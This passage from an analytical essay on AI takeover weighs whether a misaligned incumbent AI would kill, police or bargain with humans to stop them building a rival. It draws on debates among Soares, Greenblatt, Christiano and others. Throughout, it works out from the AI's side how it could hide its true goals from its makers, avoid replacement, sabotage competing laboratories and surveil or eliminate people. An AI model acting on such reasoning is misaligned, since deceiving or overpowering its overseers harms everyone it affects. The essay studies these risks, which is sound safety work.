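Caring about people also gives the rival a weakness, since the incumbent can threaten to kill them. Suppose the rival with linear goals values the survival of everyone on Earth as much as 2 per cent of the endowment. If people would survive a war between the AIs, the rival gets 5.9 per cent in a deal. If the incumbent would kill them in a war, the rival has more to lose from fighting and gets only 4.9 per cent. The rival could refuse to reward a threat that the incumbent made only to win concessions. But the danger could be real, because the incumbent might have a military reason to kill people in a war, such as stopping them from helping the rival.

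A rival that cared about people only slightly might save their lives and give them nothing else. A reader of Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives an example of such an AI. It loses 1 point for every living person it kills, gains 10 points for every star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses itself. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars, so it would give up a few stars to keep them alive. But it would never give them a star to use, because it would gain 990 more points by using the star itself. In a deal with an incumbent AI that is indifferent to people, it could give up some of its own share to keep them alive.

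The reader thinks there is only about a 1 per cent chance that training would give an AI preferences like these. If developers made an AI care about humans but got the details wrong, the reader would expect it to create crude simulated humans who constantly praise it.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* is more optimistic. An AI trained on human culture might pick up a general respect for the boundaries of other beings, and so leave people alone because they are already there, as it would a civilisation of octopuses. Such an AI wouldn't accept a design for a more powerful successor that ignored this principle. If this is true of either of the two AIs, that AI would presumably insist on the same limit in a joint successor.

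### The AI that humans might have built instead

Humans might also claim a share without building a rival. They could have built a different AI, so perhaps the incumbent would repay them for creating it. People who hope for this often appeal to logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent considers that others may have predicted its decision and acted on the prediction. Soares argues in his post on decision theory that these theories don't support the hope.

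He starts with Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers you two boxes, and you can take the first or both. The second box holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the first box only if it predicted that you would leave the second. If it is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, you do better on average by taking only the first box, and an agent that follows logical decision theory does so. But if the predictor fills the first box whatever it predicts, the same agent takes both, because it leaves the $1,000 only when doing so makes the million more likely.

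Soares thinks humans who release an AI resemble the predictor who always fills the box. Suppose they study an AI and guess it has an even chance of giving them half the universe. They release it because that averages a quarter of the universe, which seems better than what they would get from the next laboratory's AI. But they would also release a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and it would make twice as many paperclips as the honest one because it would keep the whole universe. An AI that wants paperclips therefore gains nothing by being honest.

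Humans could change this by releasing only an AI that would keep its side of the deal. They would need to understand its mind well enough to tell, and the AI would have a strong reason to deceive them. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can't interpret, and cooperates only with those who find it. An alien superintelligence could find it, so the AI could cheat humans and still be a reliable partner for aliens.

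Humans would also have to check what the AI was promising. A promise of "half the universe for good things" is worth little if the AI's concept of good differs from theirs. Soares concludes that anyone able to inspect all this could more easily build an aligned AI, and wouldn't need to bargain with a misaligned one.

The possibility of building another AI can even make it harder for humans to bargain. A reader of Soares's post gives an example in which a laboratory will release its AI, which wants paperclips, only if humans get half the universe. Another laboratory is about to release an AI that wants staples, with no conditions. If each AI can predict the other's behaviour, the first can refuse the humans' terms, leaving the second to take over and turn three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and one-quarter into staples. The paperclip AI gets more than the half it would have got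 by accepting, the staple AI gets a quarter instead of nothing, and humans get nothing.

The claim is even weaker against an incumbent that seized power. Its makers didn't release it in exchange for a share of the universe, so it has no bargain to honour.

### A share small enough to survive on

As far as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research can tell, Soares's argument against large shares is right. But he thinks it fails against a more modest claim, that misaligned AIs are fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want. Even that might be enough, according to Redwood Research. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. By Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, or roughly a quarter of a galaxy.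 Greenblatt also estimates that preserving the whole Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as computer copies of their brains might take about a trillionth.

Soares doubts that decision theory would get humans even one star. He puts a star at about 10^-24 of the reachable universe, so before refusing to give them one, the AI would have to be extremely sure that its makers' decision hadn't depended on whether it would. That takes as much evidence as correctly calling about 75 coin tosses in a row. He thinks a superintelligence could get that much by studying human brains and seeing that its makers never looked in the right place to tell what it would do.

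Someone else might offer the AI something in return for sparing people. If quantum mechanics implies that the world keeps splitting into branches, as some physicists believe, humans may have built an aligned AI in some of them. These survivors could make some paperclips in their own branch in exchange for the paperclip AI in ours sparing its humans. In another version, survivors simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. A real incumbent might then spare people in case it was in such a simulation. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends ideas of this kind against Soares. The earliest mention it cites is a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

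Soares replies that a superintelligence could tell it was in the real world, because no simulation could contain as much computing power as the world outside it. He also sees no reason for whoever runs a simulation to reward kindness to humans instead of rewarding, say, the construction of giant gold obelisks. Survivors in other branches, he argues, would have trouble working out which of many possible AIs had won elsewhere and what it wanted.

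Humanity might also survive in very few branches. Suppose it survives in 1 per cent of them, and the survivors devote a thousandth of their resources to rescuing people in the others. They could then offer each of the other branches about a hundred-thousandth of a universe, which is 10,000 times the billionth that preserving the Earth might take. But Soares points out that a 20 per cent chance of success doesn't mean that 20 per cent of branches succeed, because the outcome may be practically settled already without anyone knowing which way. If humanity needed 75 lucky quantum coin tosses to survive, the survivors could hardly secure a single star for each of the other branches, even with all their resources.

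Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, makes the much bolder claim that if the multiverse is infinite, humans and misaligned AIs should tie and get half each, because there are infinitely many of both. A commenter asked how anyone could divide an infinity among all the possible AIs and human futures, and suggested weighting them instead. The weights needn't be equal, so an infinite multiverse doesn't by itself imply that humans get half or any other particular share.

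Soares allows that friendly aliens might trade with the AI to secure a small future for people, but he counts that as relying on the aliens' compassion after humanity has lost nearly everything, not as a trade between humans and the AI. His disagreement with Greenblatt over survival is therefore mostly about whether anyone would offer the AI something in return for sparing humans, and whether the AI would care about them a little without such an offer.

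Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a small motive, from any source, to keep people alive. The reader who described the AI that gets points for stars puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Both figures are guesses. Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance that everyone would. He first put the chance of extinction at about a third, in the 2023 discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*.

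### When AIs fight each other

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about an even chance of killing billions of people. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die afterwards. An AI that moves a few days faster hardly increases the total resources available, but it can gain a much larger share of them. An AI at war might therefore wreck the Earth's climate with its factories, or seize what people need to live, even if it would have preferred to spare them. He considers this more likely than people being killed incidentally by an AI that doesn't care about them at all.

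Suppose two equally strong AIs each double in size every month and will divide the universe in proportion to their size. Keeping the Earth habitable would delay each of them by a month. If both wait, each still gets half, and together they lose about a quarter of a galaxy. If only one waits, it ends up half as large as the other and gets a third of the universe instead of half. Neither would give up a sixth of the universe for people it cared about only slightly.

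The AIs could solve this by agreeing to wait, if they had a reliable way to make such a deal. Only one of them would need to care about people, since it could compensate the other for its half of the loss, about an eighth of a galaxy. The figures are illustrative, but Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes the same problem, listing an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate as one of three reasons why a small motive to spare people might not be enough. The others are that the AI might be impatient, or might never get around to such a minor goal.

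He puts the chance that such reasons would defeat a small motive at about 20 per cent. He also puts the chance that the motive exists at 85 per cent, so people have roughly a 70 per cent chance that it protects them from industrial expansion. If a handshake removed the whole 20 per cent, their chance would rise to 85 per cent. That is an upper limit, because a handshake does nothing about impatience or carelessness.

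A deal would help humans less if the incumbent was far ahead. An incumbent 512 times as large as the late rival would lose only about 0.2 per cent of everything by waiting a month without a deal. But that is still about 39 million galaxies, so even this incumbent might refuse to wait without one.

If neither AI cared about people and nobody offered them anything in return for protecting people, a deal to merge would prevent a war between the AIs but wouldn't save any humans. The merged AI would still want the Earth's energy and materials, and it would no longer need human allies. Even if the AIs did care about people, a deal could come too late if they kept building at full speed while they negotiated. They would have to agree to stop expanding on Earth first.

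## Does the possibility of a deal remove the reason to eliminate the creators?

The possibility of a deal makes a late rival less of a problem for the incumbent, but the incumbent would still do better without a rival. In the earlier example, an incumbent with linear goals and a 99 per cent chance of winning loses 10.9 per cent of everything on average if it fights the rival, and 5.9 per cent if it makes a deal. The deal therefore reduces the average loss, and with it the incumbent's reason to prevent the rival, by a little less than half.

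What remains of the reason to eliminate the creators could lead the incumbent to kill people or only to police them, depending on how much it would lose by each.

### What each option loses

The incumbent loses q × s of everything on average by waiting, where q is the chance that humans build a rival and s is the share the rival would get in a deal. If q is 0.01 and s is 0.05, it loses 0.0005 of everything, or 10 million of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach.

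Now suppose that policing uses up a billionth of everything, which is 20 galaxies, and leaves a one-in-a-million chance that humans build a rival anyway. On average, that risk loses the incumbent 0.000001 × 0.05, or 0.00000005, of everything, which is another 1,000 galaxies.

| Option | Resources used | Chance of a rival | Average loss | Loss in galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and make a deal | None | 1 in 100 | 0.0005 | 10 million |
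| Police people | A billionth | 1 in a million | About 0.00000005 | About 1,000 |
| Kill people | Unknown | None | The full cost of killing | Unknown |

These figures are invented, but policing beats waiting by so much that they needn't be accurate. Policing would still be far better if it used a thousand times as many resources and failed a hundred times as often.

Killing people is better for the AI than policing them only if it would lose less than about 0.00000005 of everything by doing so. That loss includes the resources spent on weapons, anything people destroy while fighting back, the risk that the attack goes badly wrong, and whatever living people are worth to the AI as workers, as a source of information, or because it is slightly fond of them. If policing carried no risk of losing everything, it would be better whenever killing people carried more than about a 1-in-20-million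 chance of that outcome.

An AI that had no use for people and could kill them at no risk to itself would still gain about 1,000 galaxies by doing so. But that gain is such a small share of the total that even a very weak reason to keep people alive would outweigh it.

A deal with the rival also makes policing more attractive compared with killing, because the incumbent would lose less if policing failed. If the two AIs went to war, the incumbent would lose 10.9 per cent rather than the 5 per cent it would lose under a deal, and the remaining one-in-a-million risk of failure would carry an expected loss of about 2,000 galaxies.

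The incumbent AI might not even police humans. If they had only a one-in-a-billion chance of building a rival, waiting would lose the incumbent one galaxy on average, while policing them would use up 20.

### Policing people who resist

Soares doubts that policing would leave so little risk. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that the AI would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a rival while people did their best to subvert the monitoring. He asks why it would leave "clever antagonists" when it could take them apart. If policing had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the AI would lose about a million galaxies on average, and killing people would look much better than policing them.

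Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom about how people might share the world with digital minds, replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to every person. He thinks they would use little compared with the energy people's bodies need, and even less compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. The police could also look after people's homes and control the machinery around them. The AI would already have secure robots and computers everywhere else, so it would only need some more.

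The energy figures support him. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If each of 8 billion people had five guards that used as much power as a brain, the guards would need 800 billion watts, or about 0.2% of a trillionth of the sun's output. Nobody knows how much power a superintelligent guard would need, but each could use over 400 times as much as a brain before the total reached a trillionth of the sun's output.

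However, Shulman's estimate is about resources, and Soares is more worried about failure. A guard that uses hardly any energy might still miss something. Christiano's guess about defence against humans covers both. If we take its trillionth of resources and its one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble as upper limits, and assume that any serious trouble means a rival gets 5 per cent of the resources, the incumbent's expected loss from policing is about one galaxy.

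Neither side has any measurements. But an AI that could kill 8 billion people before they could respond could presumably also watch them closely. Soares's worry is more serious if people could get help from another AI that the guards had overlooked, because the guards would then face an opponent closer to their own ability.

The resources in people's bodies and surroundings might matter as much as the rival. Christiano guesses that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, which is between 20 galaxies and a fiftieth of a galaxy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked in years, that burning the living things on a square metre gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. An AI with enough solar collectors could therefore collect as much energy in about ten days as it would get from burning the whole biosphere.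 By Ord's figures, waiting that long would lose about five trillionths of the reachable universe, or a tenth of a galaxy, which is within Christiano's range.

Keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI for longer. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and that people with views like MIRI's would say hours or days. The AI would give up less by sparing people if the delay were shorter, so the shorter estimate is more favorable to human survival, which is the reverse of the two sides' usual positions.

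### Destroying technology instead of people

The incumbent could also spare people but destroy the technology they would need to build a rival. In the discussion under his post, Soares considered an outcome in which humanity survives but is confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level". He thought it unlikely but didn't say why, because he considered the question off-topic. Shulman replied that the AI could let people have more than that without giving up much.

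Advanced computer chips would be an obvious target. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the chips in data centres last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. The few companies that can do each step are in different parts of the world, much of their knowledge is in their engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy them.

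If the incumbent took over those companies' factories, the chips people already had would wear out within a decade. People could try to build new factories, but a chip factory is hard to hide. AI Impacts similarly argues that humans would notice an AI manufacturing semiconductors much more easily than an AI lying about its goals.

Many people could still die if the incumbent destroyed all computers, because hospitals, power grids and farms depend on them. It would do less damage if it took only the most advanced chips, or replaced people's computers with ones it controlled. But people would still know how to build an AI, and a more efficient method might let them do it with older chips, so the incumbent would probably need some monitoring as well.

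### How long would the police be needed?

Policing people has to continue year after year, while killing them happens once, and this difference can sometimes be a reason for violence. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a country that can either pay for a strong defence forever or fight one war to remove the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country's duty to future generations might require it to start the war at the best moment.

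In Powell's model, two very patient countries each have to spend part of their income on arms to keep the peace. At least one of them will prefer war if it would permanently destroy a smaller share of their combined income than they together spend on arms. For example, peace won't last if arms take up 5 per cent of that income and a war would destroy 3 per cent.

Powell's countries don't grow, but an incumbent AI probably would. Suppose its resources double every four months while the human population stays the same. A police force that takes up a tenth of its resources today will take up less than a thousandth after 28 months. If the AI sets aside that tenth at the start and lets the rest grow, its growth is delayed by only about 18 days. This delay loses it about a fifth of a galaxy by Ord's figures.

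The threat might also shrink over time. If a rival's share falls in proportion to its size relative to the incumbent, a rival that could claim 5 per cent today could claim only about 0.6 per cent if humans built it a year from now, and less than a ten-billionth if they built it in ten years. Almost all of the danger would then come in the first few years, and the incumbent could eventually stop policing. It would have to continue if a late rival might still release a weapon that spread through everything the incumbent owned, because the rival's share would then depend on the damage it could do rather than its size.

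An incumbent that stopped growing would have no such prospect. It might stop because its goals were modest, or because it didn't know how to pass on its goals and so was afraid to improve itself. It would have to police people indefinitely, which would give it more reason to look for a permanent solution.

### A promise to take very little

Humans who wanted a second AI might offer the incumbent a better bargain, in which they build a rival that agrees never to take more than a few hundred galaxies. In the illustration, the incumbent would lose less this way than by policing people. The rival would presumably be glad to exist on those terms, and the humans would have an AI of their own. But the incumbent would have good reason not to believe the rival's promise.

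A deal is difficult because any growing rival could demand more once it was stronger. Powell models this with two countries that divide a territory year after year. Either can fight at any time to try to take all of it.

In a made-up example with two AIs, the rival has a 1 per cent chance of winning a war this year and will have a 20 per cent chance next year. A war in either year would destroy a tenth of everything.

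- If the incumbent attacks now, it can expect 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891 of everything from then on.
- If it waits, the rival can expect 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, from a war next year, and won't settle for less. The incumbent can keep at most 0.82.

The incumbent also gets everything for one more year if it waits, but a single year hardly matters to an AI that plans for billions of years. It therefore attacks, although both AIs would have preferred a lasting agreement that gave the rival 0.05. Even if the rival sincerely wants to keep that agreement when it makes it, it has no way to stop itself from asking for more later.

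Under Powell's rule for patient sides, the stronger one attacks if Δ × (1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the other side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of everything that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy a tenth, an increase of more than about 11 percentage points leads to an attack. If it would destroy half, no increase is large enough. The increase also has to be rapid, which it might well be for a new superintelligence. Powell (2004) found the same basic problem in models of coups and secessionist civil wars.

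The possibility of a deal doesn't protect a rival that humans haven't built yet, because the incumbent AI can prevent its construction without fighting a war. If a war would destroy half of all resources, a rival that eventually had a 20 per cent chance of winning could still demand at least a tenth of them, which is what it would expect to get by fighting. The incumbent would rather spend a billionth on policing humans so that they never build the rival.

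Humans might try to make the promise believable by building the rival with permanent limits on its growth, or by giving the incumbent a way to switch it off. They would have to convince the incumbent that the limits would hold against a superintelligence that wanted to remove them. MIRI doesn't think humans can even reliably choose what a superintelligence will want. If the incumbent could switch the rival off at any time, the rival would give humans little protection.

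### Paying humans not to build

The incumbent could instead pay people not to build a rival. If its only alternative were to wait, it should be willing to pay up to 0.05% of everything, or 10 million galaxies. If it can police people, it won't pay more than it would lose by policing them, about 1,000 galaxies. Even 1,000 galaxies would make everyone extremely rich.

But a promise from some people wouldn't bind the rest. Suppose the payment reduces the chance of a rival from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The incumbent still loses 0.000005 of everything on average, about 100 times as much as it loses by policing. So it would want to inspect laboratories whether or not it had paid anyone.

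The most plausible deal is probably that people accept inspections in return for some benefit. The incumbent AI would have a selfish reason to keep providing the benefit if contented people reported secret projects to it, because its policing would then miss fewer of them. If its policing caught every project without their help, it could stop providing the benefit, and people would have no way to punish it.

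In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider a contract in which humans and an AI agree not to attack each other. They reject it because no one could enforce it. If the AI broke the contract by destroying humanity, there would be no courts left to hear a lawsuit, and perhaps no one left to bring one.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts can handle a dispute over a small trade, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the paper's model, which uses made-up payoffs, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves it with nothing. If both attack, they get 1,000 each, and if neither does, they get 3,000 each. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A single trade is worth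 only 3 to each side, but they can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has gained more than 5,000.

Repeated trade prevents an attack only if both sides are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade were worth 0.1 per cent less to an AI than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 to it, and it would do better to attack. The arrangement can also fail if one side expects the other to attack, because that side then gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing if it doesn't.

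People could have something to sell even to an AI that was better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein compare such an AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them herself would lose her $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI that was short of chips might likewise hire people to look after its servers, so that it could use its chips for more valuable work.

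But if the AI was short of energy, people would be using energy it needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They also accept that no cooperation is possible with an AI so powerful that it could attack and lose almost nothing, and that had no use for human work. They think few AIs would be that powerful. An incumbent that already dominates the world might be one of them.

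Soares expects trade to end even sooner. He argues that an AI will take people apart once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment. In a footnote, he adds that it would do so even earlier, to stop people from creating other AIs. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out this danger because it has only two players. Trade could even increase this danger, because people who maintain an AI's servers have access to the hardware they would need to build a rival.

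The AI could reduce that danger by setting conditions. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves, as well as a general right to privacy, which an AI could use to hide new abilities. They suggest that AIs should keep their economic rights only if they don't use their wealth to become more dangerous to humans. An incumbent AI could impose similar terms on humans, letting them trade freely as long as they gave up their privacy and did no AI research.

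### Before the AI can police anyone

An AI might want to prevent rivals long before it is strong enough to police people. At that stage, its most likely rival is the model its own makers plan to replace it with, which they would build as part of their normal business. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company has a strong incentive to switch off an AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals if it can build one that shares 80 per cent.

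Killing everyone would be a very risky way for an AI to stop a rival from being built. AI Impacts argues that an AI that did this in a world like today's would probably be destroying itself. Power stations need people to run them and to make replacement parts, and without new chips the AI would eventually have nothing to run on. It might be able to learn to do this work itself, but it couldn't be confident of that without practising, which people might notice. It could also persuade or force the right people to work for it, but it would need a great many of them, in many countries.

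One reader objected that AI Impacts hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so had missed obvious ways to make it easier, such as running on a tenth of its chips and keeping the rest as spares, or keeping alive only the engineers it needed. The objection is a good one, but the AI would still need some people, though fewer of them and for a shorter time.

Suppose killing everyone early would give the AI a 10 per cent chance of breaking down for good. It would then lose a tenth of everything on average. If humans had a 1 per cent chance of building a rival that would get 5 per cent of everything, the AI would lose only 0.05 per cent on average by waiting, which is 1/200 as much. But the chance of a rival is probably much higher at this stage. If a competing laboratory was four months behind and had an even chance of finishing an AI that would get a third of everything,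 the first AI would lose about a sixth on average by waiting. It might then accept a 10 per cent risk of breaking down if it had no other way to stop the laboratory.

A misaligned AI could probably stop a rival from being built without killing anyone. It could sabotage the competing laboratory's work, steal its computing power, or persuade a government to shut it down. If the AI's own makers trusted it, it might only have to advise them that the competing project was dangerous. Leaving people alive would also let it keep using human labour.

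Christiano still thinks weak AIs could kill a lot of people during a takeover. They might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill people because it would be hard to make sure they were harmless any other way. He thinks these reasons apply much less to a very powerful AI. A weak AI might also attack too early and fail. One commenter on Soares's post thinks this could easily happen to the first AI that tries to wipe out humanity, and people would presumably be more careful afterwards.

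Humans have the most to bargain with during this period, since the AI still needs them and could lose. Forethought's plan to pay risk-averse AIs not to rebel is meant for an AI in this position. But Powell's problem now applies to humans, who are the stronger side and expect to become the weaker one. Suppose they have a 99 per cent chance of winning a war today and will have a 1 per cent chance later. Suppose also that a war would destroy a fifth of everything. If humans attack now, they can expect about 79 per cent of what exists today. If they wait, the AI could get that 79 per cent by fighting later, so humans can count on only 21 per cent plus whatever they gain from trade.

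Salib and Goldstein believe that trade can overcome this problem because it makes both sides richer. In this example, though, trade would have to increase the total by at least 58 per cent, even if humans got all the gain. Trade with an AI might well do that over a few decades. But humans might get the same gains by shutting down the AI and trading with its replacement, and the AI would know this when it decided whether to reveal that its goals differed from theirs.

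An AI that survived this period would need people less as it built more robots. Once robots could run the power stations and chip factories, people would lose the protection that AI Impacts describes. But robots that can do the work of engineers all over the world could probably also guard the places where people might build a rival, so the AI might already be able to police people by the time it could manage without them. At first the policing would take a noticeable part of its resources, since five guards per person, each using 20 watts, would need roughly a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. An AI racing a competitor at that moment might not be willing to spare that much electricity.
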